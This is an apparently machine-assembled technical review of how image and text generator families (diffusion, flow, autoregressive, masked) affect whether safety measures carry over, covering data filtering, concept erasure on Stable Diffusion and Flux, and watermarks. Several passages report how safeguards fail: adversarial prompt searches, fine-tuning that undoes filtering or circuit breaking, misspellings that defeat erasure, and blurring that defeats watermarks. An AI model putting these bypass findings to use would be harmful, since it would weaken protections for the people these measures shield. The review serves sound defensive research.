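# Whether safety measures carry over between diffusion, flow, autoregressive and masked generators

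## How the four kinds of generator work and where safety measures attach

A generative model is a neural network trained on a large collection of examples to produce new images, text, audio or video. Such models can also produce sexual images of real people, instructions for crimes, or fakes that pass for photographs, so researchers and companies have built safety measures for them. Some measures keep a model from producing certain content, while watermarks and provenance labels make its output recognisable afterwards.

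Researchers designed most of these measures for one kind of generator. Methods that remove a concept such as nudity from an image model were designed for diffusion, the technique behind the early versions of the open image model Stable Diffusion. Statistical watermarks for text, and methods that steer when a chatbot refuses a request, were designed for language models that write from left to right. Newer generators often work differently. Flux, from the company Black Forest Labs, is a flow model. Infinity builds a picture out of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, and the language model LLaDA fills in the words of an answer in no fixed order. Researchers have to test whether an older measure still protects such a model, and the results vary a good deal between measures.

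Nearly all of these models belong to one of four families: diffusion, flow, autoregressive and masked. A model's family is the way it produces a sample, which is distinct from its backbone, the neural network that makes the predictions along the way. The two common backbones are the U-Net, which shrinks an image to a coarse grid and expands it again, and the transformer, which handles its input as a sequence of vectors that exchange information through an operation called attention. A diffusion model can use either.

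### From noise to an image: diffusion and flow

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version of diffusion that many later image models started from. Training takes a clean image x_0 and random noise of the same size, and mixes them:

x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · noise

The weight ā_t shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t runs from 1 to 1,000. The network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the predicted noise.

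Suppose an image has a single pixel, with a clean value of 2, noise of −1 and ā_t of 0.64. The mixture is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. A network that correctly predicts the noise also gives the clean value, since (1 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 2. Sampling has no clean image to recover, so the model starts from pure noise, subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this 1,000 times. Later samplers leave out the fresh noise, which makes the process deterministic. Anyone with the model can then run it backwards, at least approximately, to estimate the noise from which a finished image came. This is called inversion, and a class of image watermarks depends on it.

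Flow models also go from noise to data, by a simpler path. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, used rectified flow, which joins image and noise by a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · noise

Here t runs from 0 (clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network's target is the velocity along that line:

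v = noise − x_0

With the same pixel, the halfway point is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Sampling moves against the velocity, from t = 1 down to t = 0. A step of half a unit of time from the midpoint gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the clean value. With the exact velocity, a single step from pure noise would also reach the clean value. But the same noise could lead to many different images, so the network's best first prediction is an average over all of them, which later steps have to correct. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), which describes an image editor in the Flux series, uses the same mixture and the same target. It reports that sampling such a model usually takes 50 to 250 network evaluations, a number that further training can reduce.

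Diffusion and flow models are closely related, and a velocity can be converted into a noise prediction: noise = x_t + (1 − t) · v, which for the pixel gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1. Esser and colleagues use a similar conversion to write diffusion and flow losses in one common form, in which they differ only in how image and noise mix and how much each noise level counts. Diffusion models can also predict targets other than noise. Ho and colleagues treat noise as one parameterisation among several, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that predicting the clean image is mathematically equivalent. *ConceptAttention* (2025), a study of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, calls both of them diffusion models "for convenience". Because velocity can be converted to noise, a measure that edits the predicted noise has an obvious counterpart in a flow model. Developers still have to write that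 counterpart, since code that treats a velocity as noise will compute the wrong thing.

### From tokens to an image or a text: autoregressive and masked models

Autoregressive models work on tokens, discrete units that in text are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of simpler ones:

p(x_1, …, x_T) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, perhaps "Paris", appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. In training, the target is the token that comes next in the text, and the cross-entropy loss is large when the network gives that token a low probability. A causal mask inside the transformer prevents each position from using later tokens.

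An image model of this type needs a tokeniser to turn images into tokens and back. The tokeniser has three parts. An encoder turns the image into a small grid of vectors. A codebook holds a fixed list of vectors, and the tokeniser replaces each vector in the grid with the number of the nearest entry. A decoder turns the numbers back into pixels, with some loss. In *MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a 256 by 256 pixel image becomes a 16 by 16 grid of tokens from a codebook of 1,024, so the whole image is a list of 256 integers. Most diffusion and flow models also work on a compressed image, but they skip the codebook and keep the continuous values. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the basis for Stable Diffusion, that one such encoder and decoder can serve many different generators.

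A grid has no natural first token. The older solution was to read it row by row, like print. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, replaced this order with next-scale prediction: the model first produces a map of 1 by 1 token, then a larger map, then a larger one still, until it reaches full resolution. With maps of 1, 4 and 16 tokens, for instance, the model needs three steps, because it predicts all the tokens of one map at once. Each map depends on all the coarser ones:

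p(r_1, …, r_K) = p(r_1) · p(r_2 | r_1) · … · p(r_K | r_1, …, r_{K−1})

Each map adds what the coarser maps left out, and the decoder takes their sum as input. Infinity extends this scheme to text-to-image generation. The training target is again a set of tokens. A mistake at a coarse scale feeds into every finer scale.

Masked generators do not generate tokens in a fixed order. During training, MaskGIT replaces a random subset of an image's tokens with a placeholder, and the network must predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on all sides. Sampling starts with every position hidden. In an image of four tokens, for example, the first pass might propose a token for each position with confidences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The sampler keeps the first token, which has the highest confidence, and hides the other three again. The second pass can use the kept token, so its proposals may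 differ from the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues fill all 256 positions in 8 passes, whereas generating them one at a time, row by row, takes 256. *Muse* (2023), which makes images from text prompts in the same way, takes 24 passes for its base image.

LLaDA, described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to language. Training picks a number t at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and scores only the predictions for hidden tokens, with a weight of 1/t. The sampler starts from a fully hidden answer of preset length and uncovers it over a chosen number of steps, typically hiding the least confident predictions again at each step. The network has no causal mask, so a word near the end of the answer can influence one near the beginning. Researchers call such systems diffusion language models because hiding tokens serves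 the same purpose as adding noise to images, and companies that sell them use the same name. However, LLaDA's mechanism is much closer to MaskGIT's than to Stable Diffusion's.

Some systems belong to two families. Nie and colleagues also run LLaDA with the answer split into blocks. The model completes the blocks from left to right and fills each one by unmasking. Block diffusion models build this division into their design. A safety measure that depends on the preceding words can always use the words before the current block, but the preceding words inside the block may not exist yet. Next-scale prediction is also a mixture, sequential across scales and parallel within each. Ho and colleagues describe diffusion sampling as a generalised form of autoregressive decoding, so the boundaries between families are partly a matter of convenience. For a given measure, knowing what exists at each sampling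 step, and in what order it appears, is usually more informative than knowing the family.

### How the prompt enters

An image generator needs a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors. The encoder is usually a separate network whose weights stay frozen. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text half of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. FLUX.1-dev, the openly released version of Flux, combines a CLIP encoder with T5-XXL, a much larger encoder from a general language model, as *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) describes. Ordinary language models need no such component because the prompt is the start of the sequence.

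The vectors then reach the image by one of two routes. In cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues added to the U-Net, each image position produces a query Q, and each text vector produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. In words, each image position takes a weighted average of the text values, with the largest weights on the text whose keys best match its query. Information flows one way only, from text to image. The influence of a word therefore passes through a small and well-defined set of matrices, those that make the keys and values, which makes them a convenient target for anyone who wants to cut the link between a word and a picture.

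Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux instead put text and image vectors in one sequence and apply attention to them jointly, so the text vectors change from layer to layer in response to the image. In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image have separate weights and interact only in the attention step. Flux starts the same way, then passes the joined sequence through 38 more blocks in which text and image share weights. Neither model has an exact equivalent of the cross-attention matrices that some safety measures target.

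These two designs do not correspond to the four families. Infinity, an autoregressive model, has cross-attention layers, so in this respect it is more like Stable Diffusion 1.5 than Flux is.

### Where a measure can attach

A safety measure can attach to a generator at six points, which differ widely in what they require of the generator.

| Place | Example | What it needs from the generator |
|---|---|---|
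| Training data | Removing explicit images before training | Control of the training run; nothing specific to the family |
| Weights | Fine-tuning a model to erase a concept | Access to the weights, and a loss that fits the training target |
| Activations | Replacing or shifting internal vectors during a run | Control of the running model, and a known place where the concept acts |
| Sampling rule | Hiding a watermark in the starting noise or in the choice of tokens | A suitable step in the sampling process, with the necessary information available at that step |
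| Prompt | Refusing or rewriting a request | Requests in a form that a filter can read |
| Finished output | Checking an image with a classifier, or adding a watermark to it | The output alone |

Esser and colleagues intervened at the first place, the training data. Before they trained Stable Diffusion 3 at scale, they ran detection models over the images and removed explicit ones. This filtering does not depend on velocities or transformers. However, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Closing the Safety Gap* that developers often identify an unwanted concept only after training, when rebuilding the dataset and training again would cost too much. That cost is the main reason for working on the weights instead. Batifol and colleagues report using both classifier-based filtering and adversarial training for the Flux editor to prevent sexual images of children and of people who did not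 consent.

A safety measure that changes a model's weights and one that changes its activations can use the same map of the same model and still have very different effects. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) maps the layers, scales and image positions at which a concept's words contribute most to the picture, then uses that map in two ways. The first leaves the weights alone and, only at the mapped positions, swaps the text input of the cross-attention for a neutral text ("a person" in place of "The Batman"). The second fine-tunes the model with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, and restricts the updates to the same positions. Over 4,703 test prompts, a detector found 211 instances of nudity in the output of unmodified Infinity-8B, 55 after the swap and 75 after fine-tuning. The swap reduced image quality more. On ordinary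 prompts, it raised the FID score, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, from 29.3 to 52.4, while fine-tuning left it at 29.9.

Measures built into the sampling rule depend most on the kind of generator. A pattern in the starting noise works only if the generator starts from noise, and a watermark that picks each token according to the tokens before it works only if those tokens already exist. Filters on the prompt and the output depend least on the generator, since a classifier for violent images works on pixels whatever produced them. Changes in the generator can still affect these filters. An editor such as Kontext takes a picture as well as an instruction, so a filter that reads only text misses the picture. Output filters are also easy to remove when the user runs the software. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism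 of the safety checkers that come with open image models, and it applies equally to a sampling rule that the user can edit. How much a measure depends on the generator therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to switch off.

### Three meanings of "it transfers"

Researchers mean different things when they say that a method transfers. In the strictest sense, the artefact itself (the weights, vector or program) works on the new model without change. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) kept the detector of an existing text watermark unchanged, but they had to derive a new sampling rule to produce text that the detector would recognise.

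More often, the procedure carries over but has to be repeated on the new model to obtain new weights or vectors. Zhong and colleagues tried this with concept erasure on Infinity. The diffusion procedure trains the model so that its noise prediction for a prompt with the unwanted concept matches its prediction for a neutral prompt. When they replaced predicted noise with predicted tokens, errors built up from one scale to the next and image quality collapsed. The procedure became usable once they added a step that diffusion had not required, which was to give the network, during training, the tokens that the original model had produced for the neutral prompt.

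A safety measure's guarantee is harder to carry over than its procedure, which may run without trouble on a new model but no longer provide the assurance people adopted it for. For example, the Tree-Ring watermark places a ring-shaped pattern in the starting noise and detects it by inversion. Umrajkar and Singh (2025) applied it to FLUX.1-dev in *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks*. On untouched images, the detector found every watermark at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After blurring or added noise, the average distance between the original and recovered patterns rose from about 22 to about 38, above the cut-off of about 37 that gave the 1% rate. A watermark for images that circulate online has to survive some blurring, so a test on clean images alone would have been misleading.

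### Why a failure does not identify its cause

Umrajkar and Singh compared Flux with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and offered three explanations together for the result: the transformer that mixes text and image throughout, the T5 text encoder, and the straight paths of rectified flow. They considered the straight paths the most important, but no experiment in the paper varies one of the three while holding the other two fixed. The result therefore does not establish that flow models resist noise-pattern watermarks.

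Most of the evidence on transfer has the same difficulty, because researchers tend to move a measure from one popular model to the next, and popular models differ in many ways at once. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, the family changed from diffusion to flow and the backbone from a U-Net to a transformer. T5 joined CLIP as a text encoder. The main network grew from under 1 billion parameters to 12 billion, the compressed image went from 4 channels to 16, and the training images changed too. Fan and colleagues, who work on erasure for Flux, cite most of these differences as reasons older methods struggle. Any one of them could break a measure. For example, a method that picks out related concepts by comparing CLIP's word vectors may fail on T5 for reasons unrelated to velocities.

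Some of these parts can change while the family stays the same. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) made the U-Net of Stable Diffusion three times larger and added a second text encoder, but the model still uses diffusion. If a safety measure works on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fails on SDXL, a difference in family cannot be the reason. If a measure works on both but fails on Flux, the flow objective or the transformer is somewhat more likely to be the cause, though the failure does not show which.

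Researchers have made cleaner comparisons, but to measure the quality or ability of the models. Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants of diffusion and flow with the same architecture, data and optimiser. Averaged over 24 test settings, their best flow variant ranked 1.54 and the older noise-prediction formula 2.88, but plain rectified flow, without their change to how often training visits each noise level, ranked 5.67. This detail of training therefore mattered more than the choice between diffusion and flow. They then compared backbones under the same setup, and joint attention with separate weights for text and image clearly beat cross-attention. For token-based models, Nie and colleagues trained a masked and an autoregressive language model of 1 billion parameters with identical architecture and data, and Chang and colleagues trained an autoregressive baseline with the same tokeniser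 and settings as MaskGIT. Testing a watermark or an erasure method on such matched pairs would do much to isolate the effect of the family.

Without matched pairs, the best guide to whether a failure comes from the generator family is its mechanism. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that a left-to-right watermark needs preceding tokens, which a diffusion language model may not have produced yet. The order of generation causes this failure, so changing the text encoder or model size would not remove it. A lower detection or erasure score on a newer model is much weaker evidence about the family, unless the researchers also show which step went wrong.

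## Removing unsafe images from the training data of a flow model

Filtering the training data should be the easiest safety measure to carry from one generator family to another, because it requires no change to the generator. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a language model's training text, much as Esser and colleagues removed explicit images. It is harder to find out how much such a filter improves safety, because companies keep their datasets secret and released models differ in too many other ways to compare.

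*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which the same image model was trained many times, with only the training images changed. The model, PRX, is a rectified-flow transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. Friedrich works at the Technical University of Darmstadt and at Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux and supplied part of the computing power.

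### The dose and the response

The training set held 7.94 million synthetic images, most made by Flux and the rest by the commercial generator Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a classifier that sorts images into nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. Friedrich and colleagues removed the flagged images to make a 0% corpus and duplicated them to make corpora with higher percentages. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, then generated 10,000 pictures from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts, each meant to draw out one of the nine harms. LlavaGuard then classified the generated pictures.

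| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000, with duplicates | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with duplicates | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

At full scale, unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe images in the training data and then levels off. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers gave different rates of unsafe output, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the clean corpus, but all four ranked the 0%, 1.2% and 5% models in the same order.

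The effect appears only under adversarial prompts, where the rate of unsafe images climbs from 18.3% for the clean model to 29.2% for the most contaminated one. On safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, with no trend. Nine out of ten prompts behind the table's percentages are adversarial, so an ordinary user would see far fewer unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues also describe the step from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. That ratio means little, because it compares a training corpus with output from mostly adversarial prompts, and 16.6% of the output is unsafe even with no contamination.

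Differences of two or three points between single runs could be chance. When the team trained five models on each of two corpora, with different random seeds, the five trained on the 0% corpus ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. They averaged 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for those trained on the 1.2% corpus, and this gap of about four points is reliable.

The effect of unsafe training images varied widely by harm category. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images, yet adding those images back raised weapons in the output by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images and rose by 1.8 points in the output. Nudity and sexual content followed the contamination level most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. A filter that aims to remove as many flagged images as possible may therefore mostly remove images that have little effect on the output.

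### Proportion, count and exposure

The table shows that the proportion of unsafe images in the training data affects the rate of unsafe outputs more than their number does. Cutting the corpus from 7.9 million to 1 million images at a constant 1.2% unsafe removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images and left the output rate statistically unchanged. Putting all 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of 1 million raised the rate from 20.6% to 26.2%, although the unsafe images were the same ones. Removing a given fraction of the unsafe images therefore helps about as much at 1 million images as at 8 million. The rate also rose when the corpus was cut to 100,000 images, possibly because so small a set lacks variety.

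Every model was trained on 25.6 million examples, or about three passes over the large corpus and about 26 over the small one, so each unsafe image was repeated eight times as often with the small corpus. To separate proportion from repetition, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long. Its unsafe rate barely changed over the second half of training, from 18.4% to 18.8%. By the end, it had been trained on roughly as many unsafe examples as the 1.2% model had at the normal stopping point, where that model scored 20.0% on the same prompts. This 1.2-point gap is weak evidence that repetition matters less than proportion, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The nearly constant unsafe rate during the second half of training is stronger evidence.

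### What filtering leaves behind

The rate was still 16.6% at zero contamination, possibly because the filter had missed some unsafe images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the corpus using only images that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images and lowered the rate to 13.6%, a drop small enough that the random seed could account for much of it. They also tested whether synthetic images were the cause by using 1.5 million real photographs and other images from the web, filtered by LlavaGuard alone, but the rate rose to 23.1%.

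Changing the text encoder helped more than filtering. PRX normally uses T5-Gemma, an encoder from a language model. With the filtered corpus, PRX scored 14.7% using ordinary CLIP and 9.6% using SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to drop unsafe associations. About five points of the seven-point drop from T5-Gemma to SafeCLIP therefore come from the safety training, and two from the move to CLIP. SafeCLIP with the unfiltered 1.2% corpus scored 13.0%, which is lower than T5-Gemma with the filtered corpus.

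However, each new encoder required retraining the image model from scratch. The measure also cannot carry over to unified models that handle text and images in one network, because they have no separate encoder to replace.

The encoder does not explain the whole remainder. The team computed the average difference between T5-Gemma's vectors for unsafe and safe prompts and subtracted that direction during generation, but the unsafe rate rose from 15.6% to 16.8%. Having ruled out mislabelled images and a single faulty direction in the encoder, they attribute the floor by elimination to the backbone, which can assemble an unsafe picture from parts that were individually safe. For example, a model trained on images of knives, people and red paint has most of what it needs to depict a stabbing. The only change they made to the backbone was to triple its size, and the floor stayed at 16.3%.

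Later training can also undo part of the gain. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive images, all of which had passed all four classifiers. The clean model's rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. The most contaminated model's rate also rose, to 32.2%, so filtering still helped, but by less. A SafeCLIP model's rate rose by 9.4 points in a shorter run. The team's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more capable and its pictures more realistic, including the unsafe ones.

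### Whether the result would hold for another family

In principle, removing unsafe images from the training data should work for diffusion, flow, autoregressive and masked models alike, because training pushes all of them to reproduce the distribution of their data, even though their losses differ. If one in ten training pictures captioned "beach party" shows nudity, a well-fitted model of any family will show nudity for about one in ten such prompts. Removing those pictures should lower that rate.

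The argument only covers prompts that resemble the captions. After filtering, an adversarial prompt may have no counterpart in the data. The loss then doesn't directly constrain the output, which depends on how the network generalises. The reduction from filtering therefore has a good chance of carrying over, but the amount of unsafe output that remains is much less predictable.

The closest evidence on whether filtering training data works across generator types comes from *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026). *Pristine Models* trained a diffusion U-Net and a flow transformer on ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs. It treated 131 classes, nearly all dogs and their relatives, as safe and the other 869 as stand-ins for unsafe content. When prompted for an "unsafe" class, the U-Net produced it recognisably 67% of the time after training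 on everything and 2% after training on the safe classes alone. For the flow transformer, the figures were 56% and 0%. The two models also differ in backbone and text encoder, but that matters less here because filtering worked on both. No published study appears to have trained an autoregressive or masked image generator on the same filtered images as a diffusion or flow model.

The models trained only on safe data could rarely be made to produce unsafe images. Two automated attacks that search for adversarial prompts succeeded 33.1% and 22.7% of the time against a model trained on everything, but 1.7% of the time against one trained only on safe classes. This fits the idea that models assemble unsafe images from parts of safe ones, since photographs of dogs contain few of the parts of a garbage truck. Real harmful images share many more parts with harmless ones.

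Heavy filtering can make a model follow prompts less accurately, though. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality, but they had removed only 1.2% of the images. Sundara Rajan and colleagues started with 12 million captioned web images, removed the 38% that showed any of 11 restricted subjects, such as weapons and copyrighted characters, and trained the flow transformer on the rest. When asked for a restricted subject, the model produced it 0.11% of the time, compared with 29.1% without filtering. However, its score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, fell from 84.2 to 79.3. They propose training on all the images while steering the restricted concepts into separate attention parameters, which the developer then deletes. This raised the DPG-Bench score to 82.3, but the model produced requested restricted subjects 1.6% of the time.

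If the floor comes from combining safe parts, families could differ in how high it is. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, directly measured how well models combine properties they have seen separately, though without any safety content. Their pictures showed shapes that varied in form, colour and size, and they withheld four of the eight combinations from training. A model might have seen triangles, blue shapes and small shapes, but never a shape with two of these properties together, and then have to draw a small blue triangle. An autoregressive model that predicted discrete tokens got this hardest combination right 6.2% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a matched autoregressive model that predicted continuous values. MaskGIT, which also uses discrete tokens, failed on it under every training setting tested,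 whereas MAR, a masked generator with continuous output, succeeded. In both the autoregressive and masked families, then, the model with continuous output did better than the one with discrete output.

On this evidence, a token-based generator such as Infinity might have a lower floor than PRX after the same filtering. This is a guess from very small datasets, and large models train on far more than four combinations, although Farid and colleagues saw the same pattern in driving videos. A model that was safer only because it combined concepts badly would also be worse at ordinary requests.

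### Filtered pretraining in language models

Researchers have tested filtering more thoroughly on autoregressive language models, with results that at first seem to conflict. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list flagged documents, and in one version a small classifier then selected which of these to discard from the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topic, at about chance level in one format, but kept their general abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the material that the filter had removed, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

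PRX lost 8.7 points after harmless fine-tuning, but such fine-tuning made no difference to these language models. The comparison is loose because the language model experiment measures recall of specialised facts, while the PRX experiment measures what appears in a picture. That difference may explain the results. A language model cannot easily infer the details of a virology experiment from general text, and training on Wikipedia articles does not supply them.

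Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, got a less encouraging result from a smaller language model. They gave all their models the usual training to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems and attacked them. Attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time against the model pretrained on only the safest text, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered text. Adding text worked better than removing it. The rate was 33.6% with harmful passages rewritten in an educational style. Examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and moral explanations to 20.0%. Tagging the remaining harmful passages during training lowered it to about 8%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a benefit from adding such material early, within the first fifth of pretraining.

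O'Brien and colleagues suggest reconciling the two results by separating knowledge from tendencies. A filter can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents. A tendency, such as being willing to go along with a harmful request, can emerge anyway because it needs no particular document. They present this as speculation, but the image results look similar. Filtering reduced nudity, which requires a model to know what something looks like, but had little effect on hate, which depends on the meaning of a scene. The type of harm may therefore be a better guide than the generator's family to whether a filter will work on a new generator.

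The effect of model size is less clear. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge from language models, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering worked better as models grew. For the largest models, filtering out individual tokens was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in the compute spent on learning medicine. Tripling the size of PRX brought no comparable gain, but that tests only one increase in size, on a different kind of task.

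Even thorough filtering of training data can't stop a model from using harmful information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models used it about as readily as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text, prevented this but failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. An image editor trained on filtered pictures could have the same weakness, since the user can upload the kind of picture that the filter removed.

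## Concept erasure moved from Stable Diffusion to Flux

Most work on removing nudity, artists' styles or protected characters from a trained model changes its weights. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published the two methods that became standard on Stable Diffusion. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD, 2023) briefly retrains the model to avoid a concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE, 2024) rewrites a few matrices in a single calculation. Both are hard to apply to Flux, because ESD works on predicted noise, whereas Flux predicts velocity, and UCE edits cross-attention layers, which Flux does not have.

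### ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion

ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. Both receive the same partly denoised image x_t. The teacher predicts the noise twice, once for the concept's prompt c (say, "nudity") and once for an empty prompt ∅. The difference between the two predictions is what the concept contributes at that step. Ordinary sampling adds a multiple of this difference to make a picture follow its prompt closely, a technique called classifier-free guidance. ESD subtracts it:

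ε_target = ε*(∅) − γ · [ε*(c) − ε*(∅)]

Here ε* is the teacher's prediction and γ sets how far the target moves away from the concept. The student trains on the squared distance between its own prediction for c and this target:

loss = ‖ε(c) − ε_target‖²

The method needs no example images, only the concept's name. But it is slow because every training step has to run the sampler part of the way to get a fresh x_t, as Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEM*, a paper on erasure for flow models.

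UCE involves no training. It edits the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers directly. Let W_0 be one of them, c_i the text vectors to erase, c_i* their neutral replacements, and c_j the vectors to keep. UCE finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ_i ‖W c_i − W_0 c_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_0 c_j‖²

The first sum is small if the new matrix treats "Van Gogh" as the old one treated "painting". The second is small if everything on the keep list comes out as before. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

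W = (Σ_i W_0 c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_0 c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes seconds, but the least-squares solution is a compromise between redirecting the target concept and preserving others. If "golf ball" and "tennis ball" have similar vectors, redirecting one tends to shift the other too. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on this side effect and show that the bound rises with the overlap between the two vectors.

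### The same target in noise and in velocity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues left ESD out of their Flux experiments. They called it incompatible, on the grounds that it operates on predicted noise while flow models predict a vector field. A little algebra shows that the recipe itself carries over. The usual conversion from velocity to noise holds for any prompt:

ε = x_t + (1 − t) · v

Substituting this into ESD's target gives

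ε_target = x_t + (1 − t) · {v*(∅) − γ · [v*(c) − v*(∅)]}

The x_t terms cancel inside the square brackets, which leaves one x_t outside. The expression in braces is ESD's target with velocities in place of noise, so call it v_target. The student's noise prediction is x_t + (1 − t) · v(c), and subtracting the target from it leaves

ε(c) − ε_target = (1 − t) · [v(c) − v_target]

At any step before t = 1, a student that hits one target therefore hits the other.

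For example, a pixel might have the value 0.5 at t = 0.5, with the teacher predicting a velocity of −3 for the empty prompt and −5 for the concept. With γ = 1, the velocity target is −3 − (−5 + 3) = −1. Expressed as noise, the same predictions are −1 and −2, so the noise target is −1 − (−2 + 1) = 0. Converting the velocity target to noise gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The corresponding values for the finished pixel are 2 for the empty prompt, 3 for the concept and 1 for ESD's target.

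The two losses differ because squaring turns the factor into (1 − t)², which is 0.01 at t = 0.9, near the start of sampling, and 0.81 at t = 0.1. A loss written in velocities therefore gives the early steps far more weight than a literal translation of the noise loss would. Reducing a network's error at one step can increase its error at another, so the two losses will produce somewhat different students. The difference is a matter of tuning and does not make ESD incompatible with flow.

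Several teams have run ESD on Flux. Fan and colleagues use it as one component of their own method, training with the velocity target above and γ = 2, and also tested it alone. Grebe and colleagues rewrote ESD from its official code. ESD is also a baseline for Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, and in *FlowErase-RL* (2026). The claimed incompatibility applies to ESD's original program, which would treat a velocity as noise, but not to the method itself. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also excluded adversarial methods for lack of direct support in flow matching, but Fan and colleagues ran two of them on Flux.

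### What Flux does not have

UCE has the opposite problem. Its formula doesn't involve noise or velocity, but it needs a matrix that takes only the prompt as input. Inside Flux's blocks, the text vectors change from layer to layer, so the equation has no fixed input. Only Flux's two entry layers, one for T5's output and one for CLIP's, still take the prompt alone. Grebe and colleagues applied UCE to these layers, as UCE's developers had suggested.

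They could not apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it combines the T5 and CLIP vectors before projecting them. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are both rectified-flow transformers, so the difference comes from how each model connects its text encoders, not from the flow objective or the transformer.

ESD's loss is not defined in terms of cross-attention, but using it still requires choosing which weights to train. Grebe and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices on the query and key layers of Flux's early blocks, with about 7.5 million parameters compared with the model's 12 billion. They note that good settings for ESD are less established on Flux than on the older models. A poor result may therefore be partly due to the settings.

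Flux retains some of the link between words and images found in Stable Diffusion. Fan and colleagues found that each prompt token still has its own columns in the joint attention map, and that setting a concept's columns to zero removes it from images generated from simple prompts. Used alone, this method is fragile, since misspelling the word defeats it.

The T5 encoder causes problems for methods that look for related concepts to erase along with the target or to protect. Fan and colleagues compared T5's vector for "nude" with those for its whole vocabulary of over 30,000 words, and the nearest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5 is designed to represent whole sentences, and its vectors for single words don't reliably reflect meaning. Its output is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, so searching for suitable prompts during training takes a lot of computation.

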